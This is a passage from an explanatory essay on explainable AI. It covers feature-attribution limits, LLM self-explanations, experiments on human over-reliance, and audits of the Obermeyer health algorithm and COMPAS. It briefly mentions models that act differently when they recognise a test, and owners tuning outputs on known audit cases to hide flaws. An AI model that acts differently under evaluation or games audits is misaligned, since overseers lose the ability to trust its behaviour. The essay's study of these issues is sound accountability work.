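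*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on choices, such as the reference case and the meaning of a "missing" input, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should report these choices. A reader can then at least tell whether two explanations are answers to the same question.

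A single method can also explain the same case differently from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this can happen with LIME because it picks its variants at random. Running LIME again with more variants reveals the problem and reduces it.

Retraining the model causes instability that is harder to remove. When two inputs are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that SHAP rankings of the most important inputs were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets when only the random seed for training changed. Although each ranking may describe its own model correctly, a lender that retrains every month could give similar applicants different main reasons from one month to the next.

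Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Strongly correlated inputs then come out tied. The average is a good guide to what the data support, but it describes all 25 models rather than the one that refused the applicant. To explain that refusal, the lender would need to use the SHAP values for that model or make its decisions with all 25.

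### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a feature attribution to infer whether changing a feature would change a model's prediction can be no better than guessing. People often make this inference. For example, if income has a large positive value in an explanation of someone's predicted risk, they infer that a different income would have altered the result.

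A feature's SHAP value does not necessarily show how a prediction would change if that feature changed slightly. In a model that predicts risk from income alone, the SHAP value of income is the applicant's predicted risk minus the average prediction for a reference group. Suppose two models both give an applicant a risk of 40% and both average 40% across the group. Income then has a SHAP value of zero in both models, but if the applicant earned slightly more, one model's prediction might fall sharply and the other's might rise. The SHAP values match because they depend on predictions for the whole group, including people whose incomes are far from the applicant's.

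The theorem covers every method that meets two conditions. First, the values the method assigns to the inputs must add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. Second, if a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, an input's value must depend only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. For any rule that uses these values to guess whether a model's output rises or falls with an input, the worst-case success rates on rising models and on falling models add up to at most 100%, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

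The proof assumes a model that can behave in almost any way on inputs that differ from the person's, as neural networks can. It does not apply to linear models, whose attributions do reveal the direction of an effect. It also concerns the worst case, so attributions might still work for the networks that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training 10 networks on each. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved an input up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then tested whether the attributions could predict which direction was better and identify the inputs that mattered most.

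SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. These results mean that a bank should not use a Shapley value to tell a customer what to change, though they don't make it false as a way of dividing up a prediction.

Some of the difficulty comes from giving every input its own score. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that this can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and that scoring related inputs as a group avoids the failure. However, the explanation is then less specific, such as "your debts" instead of a particular loan.

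Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Suppose the output can never change faster than an input does, and an auditor wants to know whether moving one input by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. Their formula gives n random trials a 1 − 0.6ⁿ probability of detecting such an effect, or 92% for five trials. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. They estimate that testing ten pixels where a watermark might appear would take about 20,000 runs. A computer can feasibly do that many, but not enough to check every combination of pixels in an X-ray.

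### The defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue, in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, that critics ask too much of these explanations. Doctors' own stated reasons are often inexact, yet colleagues rely on them, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. An explanation that only approximates a black box can therefore still give a doctor functional understanding, meaning the ability to predict how the output would change if the patient's data were different. The paper also cites an experiment in which saliency maps helped radiologists decide when to overrule a model.

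They also argue that a doctor who follows a model needs evidence that doing so was reasonable. A post-hoc explanation can be part of that evidence, along with information about the model's reliability, its training data, its known weaknesses and the people who built it.

Both arguments lower the standard for an explanation, but neither removes the need to test it. Functional understanding consists of predictions about the model, and experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP can fail at those predictions. An example from Hatherley and colleagues' own paper shows why justifications need testing too. A manager rejects a proposal and blames the budget, but is really worried about their own job. A tight budget is a good reason to say no, but finding more money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if a reason played no part in a model's output, a patient who acts on it would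 not change that output.

### Written reasons from language models

A language model can answer a question and then explain its answer in fluent prose. The explanation is further output from the network, not a record of the calculation that produced the answer. It may be accurate, but its fluency is not evidence of that. In *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026) mention the danger that a convincing but incorrect explanation could mislead users.

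Their own system uses a language model to explain a different model. A random forest predicts whether a patient has diabetes, LIME produces an attribution, and a language model with access to medical reference texts turns the attribution into readable prose. The language model also makes its own prediction and explains it. Its predictions matched the forest's in 82% of test cases, and the system shows the language model's explanation only when the two match. This prevents the system from showing an explanation that contradicts the forest's prediction. But two models can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, and text based on medical references will tend to describe how diabetes works, which may differ from how the forest made its prediction. A hospital that buys such a product should check that the text matches the attribution and that the attribution matches the forest's behavior.

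An auditor can test a language model's explanation of its own answer by changing the facts in the prompt. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan in 95 of 100 runs, and its explanation cites a short employment history. The auditor changes six months of employment to ten years, and the model still recommends refusal in 94 runs. When the auditor restores the original history and changes only the applicant's name, refusals drop to 60. The name evidently influenced the answer, though the explanation left it out. The employment result is harder to interpret. If the applicant also has high debt, either problem might be enough for a refusal, in which case removing only one would not change the recommendation. The auditor has to remove both, and then each one separately, before calling the stated reason false.

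Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the components inside a network that carry a piece of information or perform a step, then alter them to see whether the output changes. In principle, this could detect a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, which questioning the model might miss. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes some practical successes, including edits to a network's weights that correct a specific behaviour. It also mentions that Anthropic analysed a model's internal activity during a safety audit of its Claude models in 2025.

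However, they also list many obstacles. Many studies of language models examine the prediction of a single token (a word or part of a word), while a medical or legal answer is hundreds of tokens long. Most methods need direct access to the network's weights, which the owners of the leading commercial models do not release. Rewording the instructions or training the model further is often a better way to change its behaviour. The findings may also be statements such as "layers 7 and 9 interact", which a radiologist cannot use.

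For a single diagnosis or refusal, this kind of internal evidence therefore works best as support for a test on the inputs. If a developer claims that one component carries the applicant's ethnicity into the decision, disabling that component should change the decision in the same direction as changing the ethnicity on the form. A developer can run that comparison, but a patient or defendant usually can't, because it requires access to the model's weights.

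### Fidelity tests to demand

A buyer or auditor can ask for the following tests, carried out on the version of the model that makes the decisions.

| Test | How to run it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Ask which method, reference cases and treatment of missing inputs the supplier chose, then try a reasonable alternative | The main reasons change |
| Agreement | If the explanation makes predictions, compare them with the black box's on new cases, counting refusals or alerts separately | Agreement is high overall but poor among refusals |
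| Changed inputs | Alter the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, then an equal number of others | The others move the output just as much |
| Counterfactual | Enter the altered case | The decision stays the same |
| Random weights | Replace what the network has learned with random numbers | The saliency map hardly changes |
| Planted clue | Train a copy of the model on data where only one known clue predicts the outcome | The explanation points elsewhere |
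| Repetition | Rerun the explanation, then retrain the model | The main reasons change |
| Real records | Compare outputs for similar real people from different groups | The groups differ, but the explanation shows no sign of it |

If there is time for only one check, changing the inputs is usually the best choice, because it tests the claim that most readers take from an explanation. However, an altered record can describe an impossible patient, and inputs that can substitute for each other have to change together.

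The acceptable failure rate for an explanation method depends on who reads the explanations. A developer looking for bugs can use a method that is right seven times in ten, because each explanation is a lead to investigate. A refused loan applicant receives one explanation and usually cannot investigate it, so the lender should run the changed-inputs or counterfactual test on that applicant's case before sending the explanation.

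## Checking that an explanation improves the decision

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the doctor or judge who reads it. To find out whether it helps, a researcher has to compare how often people reach the right answer when they see only the model's prediction and when they also see the explanation.

An average over all cases can mislead, because an explanation may simply make people more willing to follow the model. That raises their accuracy when the model is right and lowers it when the model is wrong. The two have to be measured separately:

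combined accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Here a is the share of cases the model gets right, R is the person's accuracy on those cases, and W is the person's accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong. Someone who always follows the model has an R of 100% and a W of zero, so they are as accurate as the model. To be more accurate on yes-or-no decisions, they must overrule more wrong predictions than correct ones. If the model is right in 80 of 100 cases and someone overrules 5% of its correct predictions, they get four of those cases wrong and must correct at least five of the model's 20 errors to be more accurate than it.

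### Clinicians shown a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

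Each clinician judged two patients without AI and six with it, three using predictions from a standard model and three using predictions from a deliberately biased one. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray the model relied on. Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI, and the table shows the changes from that baseline in percentage points.

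| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could easily be chance. The maps may have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly did not make up for the accuracy lost because of the biased model.

The heat maps did reveal the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to benefit, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and discount the prediction. A plain statement that the model raises the estimate for everyone over 80 would have been easier to use, though the experiment did not include one.

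### When a readable model makes people miss its errors

People can overlook a model's mistakes even when the model is simple enough to read without a heat map. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four online experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but all versions predicted the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

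The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. People who saw it were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Everyone with a model did better than people without one, and on average they would have done better still by accepting its predictions unchanged.

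The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it did not account for the unusual ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see the formula made estimates closer to this price than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices reduced to typical US levels.

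The likely cause is that the numbers in the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice that the apartment was odd. In the last experiment, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and among them, people who saw the formula did about as well as those who didn't. The disadvantage also disappeared in an experiment where people estimated every price before they saw the model, although that experiment differed in other ways too.

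These participants were members of the public paid a couple of dollars, and a judge or radiologist might examine an unusual case more carefully. But the result undermines the assumption that showing people how a model works will help them catch its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, however, used the formula to predict where the model would fail, and so came up with an apartment with three bathrooms. A readable model may therefore be most useful to a reviewer who has time to look for weaknesses before anyone relies on it. The reviewer can then add a warning to the cases each weakness affects, as the pneumonia team could have done for patients with asthma.

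### What the pooled experiments show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 experiments on yes-or-no decisions. People who had both predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who had the predictions alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy were ten percentage points, the smaller difference would be an improvement of about one point.

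Even that may overstate the advantage, which was 0.28 in the experiments with the highest risk of bias and 0.05 in those with the lowest, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. A supplier who compares its full product with unaided staff therefore mostly measures the benefit of the predictions, so a buyer should ask for a comparison between the full product and the predictions alone.

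Experiments with specialists give similar results. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with saliency maps added. The 0.8-point gain from the maps was not statistically significant. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), expert dermatologists did no better with AI advice and explanations than with AI advice alone. Combining the dermatologists' independent judgements with the AI's raised accuracy by three points.

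*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and found that all three explanations tested helped people detect deceptive text, but that explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative. The paper attributes the difference to how much the explanations added to what people already knew. Most readers can already tell whether a review is favourable. Detecting a fake one is much harder, and in one of the datasets analysed in *Beyond AI advice*, unaided people spotted deceptive hotel reviews only 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

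An explanation can help even when the prediction is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that some people reading radiology reports changed a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation for an incorrect AI prediction. Explanations are supposed to have this effect, but other experiments have not found it consistently. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy on cases that the AI got wrong was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation. On cases the AI got right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%, though the experiment was too imprecise to show whether explanations affected the two kinds of case differently.

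### Why people follow wrong predictions

Over-reliance is following a model even when it is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking 623 members of the public whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Everyone judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that classified ten of them correctly. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same label, or reasons written by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points the AI's help changed their accuracy by.

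| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written reasons look best in the last column, but they also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. In every 1,000 images, they would lead to about 40 more correct answers where the AI was right and about 11 more mistakes where it was wrong, compared with the bare prediction. That may not be worthwhile if the extra mistakes are mostly missed melanomas and the extra correct answers mostly spare people a needless visit to a doctor. Across all the groups, people with the AI were right 75.8% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 83.3% of the time.

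The language model gave reasons for whatever label the AI had chosen. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, the written explanation applied the usual warning signs for melanoma to it, noting for example that its two halves did not match. A dermatologist might have seen that the criteria fitted badly, but most of the public could not. When the AI was right, people relied on the written explanations more than on heat maps or similar images, even if dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

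Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They benefited from language-model explanations whether the AI was right or wrong, although the prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first answer most. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that the tendency to be misled fell sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an explanation tested on doctors will be safe in an app for patients.

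Making an explanation more persuasive does not make it more useful. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw the AI's predictions without explanations were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who read neutral explanations and lower among those who read explanations written to persuade.

An explanation can help someone catch errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor distrusts any prediction whose explanation looks odd. If 10% of explanations look odd whether the prediction is right or wrong, the doctor will distrust 10 predictions, 8 of them right. If explanations look odd for 5% of the correct predictions and 60% of the wrong ones, the doctor will distrust 16 predictions, 12 of them wrong.

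Saliency maps often do not meet this requirement, as the near-identical maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" showed. Rudin criticises researchers who show such maps only for correct labels, since the maps could look the same even if the model were always wrong. A buyer should ask to see explanations for a mixture of right and wrong predictions, without being told which are which. If the buyer's experts cannot identify the wrong predictions better than by guessing, the explanations are unlikely to help anyone decide when to overrule the model.

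### Adding facts that the model lacks

A person may have good reason to depart from a prediction when they have relevant information that the model does not use. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which does not include the seriousness of the current charge in its score. Judges are supposed to combine the two, but the score does not show that the charge is missing, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of it. A judge who assumes that COMPAS has already counted the charge may leave it out. With a different tool that does include the charge, a judge who raises the estimate for a serious crime would count it twice.

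An invented example shows what the adjustment requires. A model estimates a 50% risk of rearrest for each of 200 people, and police later rearrest 100 of them. A judge knows that one defendant has completed a drug treatment programme, which the model does not take into account. Of those rearrested, 20 had completed such a programme, as had 40 of those not rearrested. Police therefore rearrested 20 of the 60 people who had completed a programme, so the judge should lower the estimate for this defendant from 50% to about 33%.

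If the model had already used the programme as an input, the estimate should stay at 50%, because completing the programme should make no further difference among people with the same score. To adjust correctly, the judge needs a list of the model's inputs, the values it used for this defendant, and evidence of how much the missing fact matters among people with similar scores. A probability is also easier to adjust than a label such as "high risk". An additive points score provides most of this, but someone has to collect the evidence about the missing fact separately.

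Some facts should change the decision but not the estimated chance of rearrest. A serious charge may not make rearrest more likely, but it may make the possible harm worse. If a judge turns a score of six into an eight because the crime was violent, nobody can tell afterwards whether the judge thought rearrest was more likely or the possible harm was worse. Recording the estimate separately from the other reasons would make the decision easier to review.

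Seeing a score can also change how people weigh other factors. Government Technology describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw a risk tool's predictions gave more weight to the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They did not seem to notice this change, which led to harsher decisions for Black defendants than for white ones. Listing the model's inputs would not prevent this, so a court has to compare decisions made with and without the score.

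### A sentence predictor that public defenders did not use

People can also reject a model that would have helped them. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, software that predicted their clients' sentences. Abrams had been looking for a public defender's office to join such a trial about ten years earlier, according to an email printed in Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016). Abrams hoped the predictions would help inexperienced lawyers and let lawyers show doubtful clients that a plea deal was good. The plan was to choose at random which lawyers received the software first.

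The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the software was better than they were at predicting sentences. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. From interviews and a prediction quiz, Abrams and colleagues identified three obstacles:

- The lawyers were used to their existing ways of working and doubted that the software would benefit them enough to justify a change.
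- Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had, even though its predictions were more accurate than their intuition.
- Designing the algorithm raised difficult ethical questions, which can reduce users' trust.

A better explanation might have eased the distrust, for instance by listing what the software left out so that lawyers could adjust for it. But it could have done little about lawyers who saw no reason to open the program. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges in Pennsylvania disregarding a risk assessment tool, and better explanations may do little there too.

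The lawyers' objection was partly reasonable, because a client's circumstances can matter a great deal in an individual case. But a missing fact is a reason to adjust a prediction, and the lawyers' own estimates were less accurate than the software's even though they had that fact. A lawyer who adjusted the software's prediction might have been more accurate than either, but the lawyers used the software too little for the trial to test this.

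### Running a test before deployment

An organisation can test an explanation on past cases with known outcomes before it affects anyone. It should recruit the people who will use the model and randomly assign them to work unaided, with predictions only, or with predictions and explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small version of this test, in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients under these three conditions. If the same people work under all three, the organisation should vary the order, or improvement from practice may look like a benefit of the explanation.

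The test cases must include some that the model gets wrong. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a trial with 121 clinicians in which the AI's advice was meant to be correct, so its results cannot show what would happen after bad advice. Since a good model makes few errors, a tester usually has to include a higher share of errors than clinicians would normally see, and then correct for this when calculating the average.

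Suppose half of the test cases are ones the model gets wrong, and the results are as follows.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Average in the test | Average if the model is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 90% | 40% | 65% | 85.0% |
| With explanation | 94% | 30% | 62% | 87.6% |

The explanation seems harmful in the test but would increase average accuracy in use. In 1,000 real cases, it would lead to 36 more correct decisions where the model is right and 10 fewer where it is wrong. The organisation should decide before the test how many extra errors it will accept in cases where the model is wrong, and check whether those errors fall mainly on one group of patients or defendants.

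A useful test needs more people than most organisations expect. Each group has to make about 400 decisions on cases the model gets wrong to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point change in people's accuracy on those cases. That means 40 people per group if each judges ten cases, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Detecting a five-point change takes about four times as many decisions. Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians and still could not tell whether a 2.3-point improvement was real. A single clinic will probably have to run a trial with other clinics or ask the supplier for one.

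Written cases make such trials cheaper. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a test of AI advice on 20 trainee radiologists using invented patients, and recommends that institutions run similar simulations before using AI on real patients. However, reading a description of a scan is a different task from reading the scan itself, so a final test should use real images.

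The organisation should also compare ways of presenting the model. One option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the prediction. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both the public and the physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first. Another option is to pilot the predictions without any explanation, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends. The organisation can then learn what information people are missing and choose an explanation that supplies it.

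If the results are good, the organisation should run a short trial in ordinary work and record how often people open the tool, read the explanation and overrule the prediction. The public defenders' enthusiasm beforehand was a poor guide to whether they would use the software. If an explanation does not improve decisions, the organisation should leave it off the main screen but can keep it for auditors, who use it differently and have more time to study it.

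## Auditing a model and holding its owner to account

A doctor or judge sees one case at a time, so they cannot tell whether a model treats one group of people worse than another. Detecting this requires an auditor who examines many decisions together. The auditor may work for the model's owner or a regulator, or may be a journalist working independently. How much an audit can establish depends on what information the auditor can access.

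### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing else. An auditor can be limited to this access even if the model is simple. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model's development and use, such as the training data, the code and the owner's own test results. Some auditors cannot even submit inputs and have to work from records of past decisions.

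| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past outputs | How often each group gets each result | Whether the results were right |
| Past outputs and true outcomes | Accuracy, calibration and errors in each group | Why the groups differ |
| The ability to submit cases | Whether changing an input changes the output | How the model treats cases nobody tries |
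| Training data and development records | What the developer trained the model to predict, and on whom | What the model learned from the data |
| The model itself | How it calculates an output, if people can follow it | Whether decisions based on it turn out well |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor should at least be able to submit cases to the model. This works for any kind of model and lets the auditor test situations that have not yet come up.

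Casper and colleagues think that querying a model and seeing its outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. An owner who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases and leave the flaw in place, much as the owner of a biased model can hide its bias from LIME. There are also too many combinations of inputs to try. A COMPAS assessment, for instance, draws on 137 questions. They conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditors had, because a clean result means little without that information.

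In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Auditors also have more options than Google's claim suggests. In an audit of a medical algorithm, the most useful information was in neither the code nor the outputs.

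### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Commercial algorithms help choose the patients, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of an academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

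At the threshold for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the list from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm did not use race. Its bias came from its label, the outcome developers train a model to predict. The label was each patient's medical costs in the coming year, which the developer treated as a measure of need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including transport, the demands of work and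 child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination.

The model predicted costs accurately. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared scores only with costs would have found the model well calibrated for both groups and passed it. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with how ill patients were, which they could measure from the hospital's records. Reading the model's formula might not have revealed the bias, since the weight on each diagnosis could look sensible. To explain the bias, the researchers needed to know that the model had been trained to predict cost.

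They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

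A developer could defend any of these labels, but the last one nearly doubles the number of Black patients who get help.

Doctors who reviewed the candidates corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score.

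The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that such audits are rare, because outsiders without the training data and the label can document a disparity but only guess at its cause.

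### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's reporters had to audit COMPAS without access to its internals. They used a public-records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts behind this table, in which "higher-risk" means a medium or high score.

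| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False alarms: labelled higher-risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Misses: labelled low-risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Correct labels: had a new arrest, among those labelled higher-risk | 63% | 59% |

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) presented the false alarms and misses as evidence that the software was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis and defended the test's accuracy. Its defence eventually relied on the last row of the table, where a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both groups, a rough form of calibration.

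Both sets of figures are correct, and they conflict for a mathematical reason. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will be arrested again. In each group, a model labels 60% of these people higher-risk, and 60% of everyone it labels higher-risk is arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will have a new arrest | 50 | 20 |
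| Correctly labelled higher-risk | 30 | 12 |
| Wrongly labelled higher-risk | 20 | 8 |
| Correct labels | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| False alarms | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Someone in group A who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to get a higher-risk label as a similar person in group B. To match group A's false-alarm rate of 40%, the model would have to mislabel 32 people in group B instead of 8. Only 12 of its 44 higher-risk labels in that group (27%) would then be right, so a judge could no longer read the label the same way for both groups.

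The general relationship is

false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

where p is the share of the group with a new arrest, v is the share of higher-risk labels that are right, and m is the share of people with a new arrest whom the model missed. If v and m are the same in two groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the model raises no false alarms at all. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this result for risk scores in 2016, and Chouldechova proved one for labels in 2017.

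The formula also indicates how much of the gap in Broward County was unavoidable. If COMPAS had missed 28% of white defendants who were arrested again, as it did for Black defendants, and 63% of its higher-risk labels had been right in both groups, the false-alarm rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Northpointe could have equalised the miss rates, but it could not have equalised the false-alarm rates as well while keeping the higher-risk labels equally accurate for both groups.

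Examining the model cannot show which kind of equality matters more, so someone has to choose and defend the choice. A judge wants the risk label to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled high risk.

Another weakness is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, COMPAS has the same fault as the health algorithm, and an auditor could not detect it by comparing scores with arrests. The auditor would need a separate measure of offending, which ProPublica did not have.

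ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its two-year dataset. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting the mistake lowers the share of people with a new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rates of false alarms and misses barely change, but the shares of correct labels, 63% and 59%, are probably too high. An outsider could find this mistake because ProPublica had published its data.

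### Whether COMPAS used race

ProPublica also ran a regression, because unequal errors do not show that a model uses race. After allowing for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and any new arrest, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk label.

Rudin objects that a model built to imitate another can use race even when the original does not. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, apply this objection to COMPAS, which they partly reconstructed. They found that the score does not seem to change linearly with age, although its creator had said it did. After they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, what remained of the scores did not necessarily depend on race. They fault ProPublica for assuming a linear relationship. ProPublica's published regression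 sorts people into three age bands instead, but these can mislead in the same way.

Suppose a secret score labels everyone under 30 higher-risk and ignores race. A regression puts everyone aged 25 to 45 in one band. If 60% of the Black defendants in that band are under 30, and 30% of the white defendants are, the score labels the Black defendants higher-risk twice as often. The regression treats everyone in the band as the same age, so being Black appears to double the chance of the label.

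Rudin and colleagues also found that a model using only age is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. But their reconstruction does not prove that COMPAS ignores race. The formula includes factors such as education and employment, which could carry some of the same information as race, and ProPublica reported that Northpointe would not share the specific calculations. Publishing the formula would settle the question, and being able to submit two questionnaires that differ in a single answer might also settle it.

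Proof that COMPAS does not use race would not show that it is unbiased, since the health algorithm was biased without using race. The objection to the regression invalidates ProPublica's explanation of COMPAS's errors, but it does not affect ProPublica's comparison of those errors.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake

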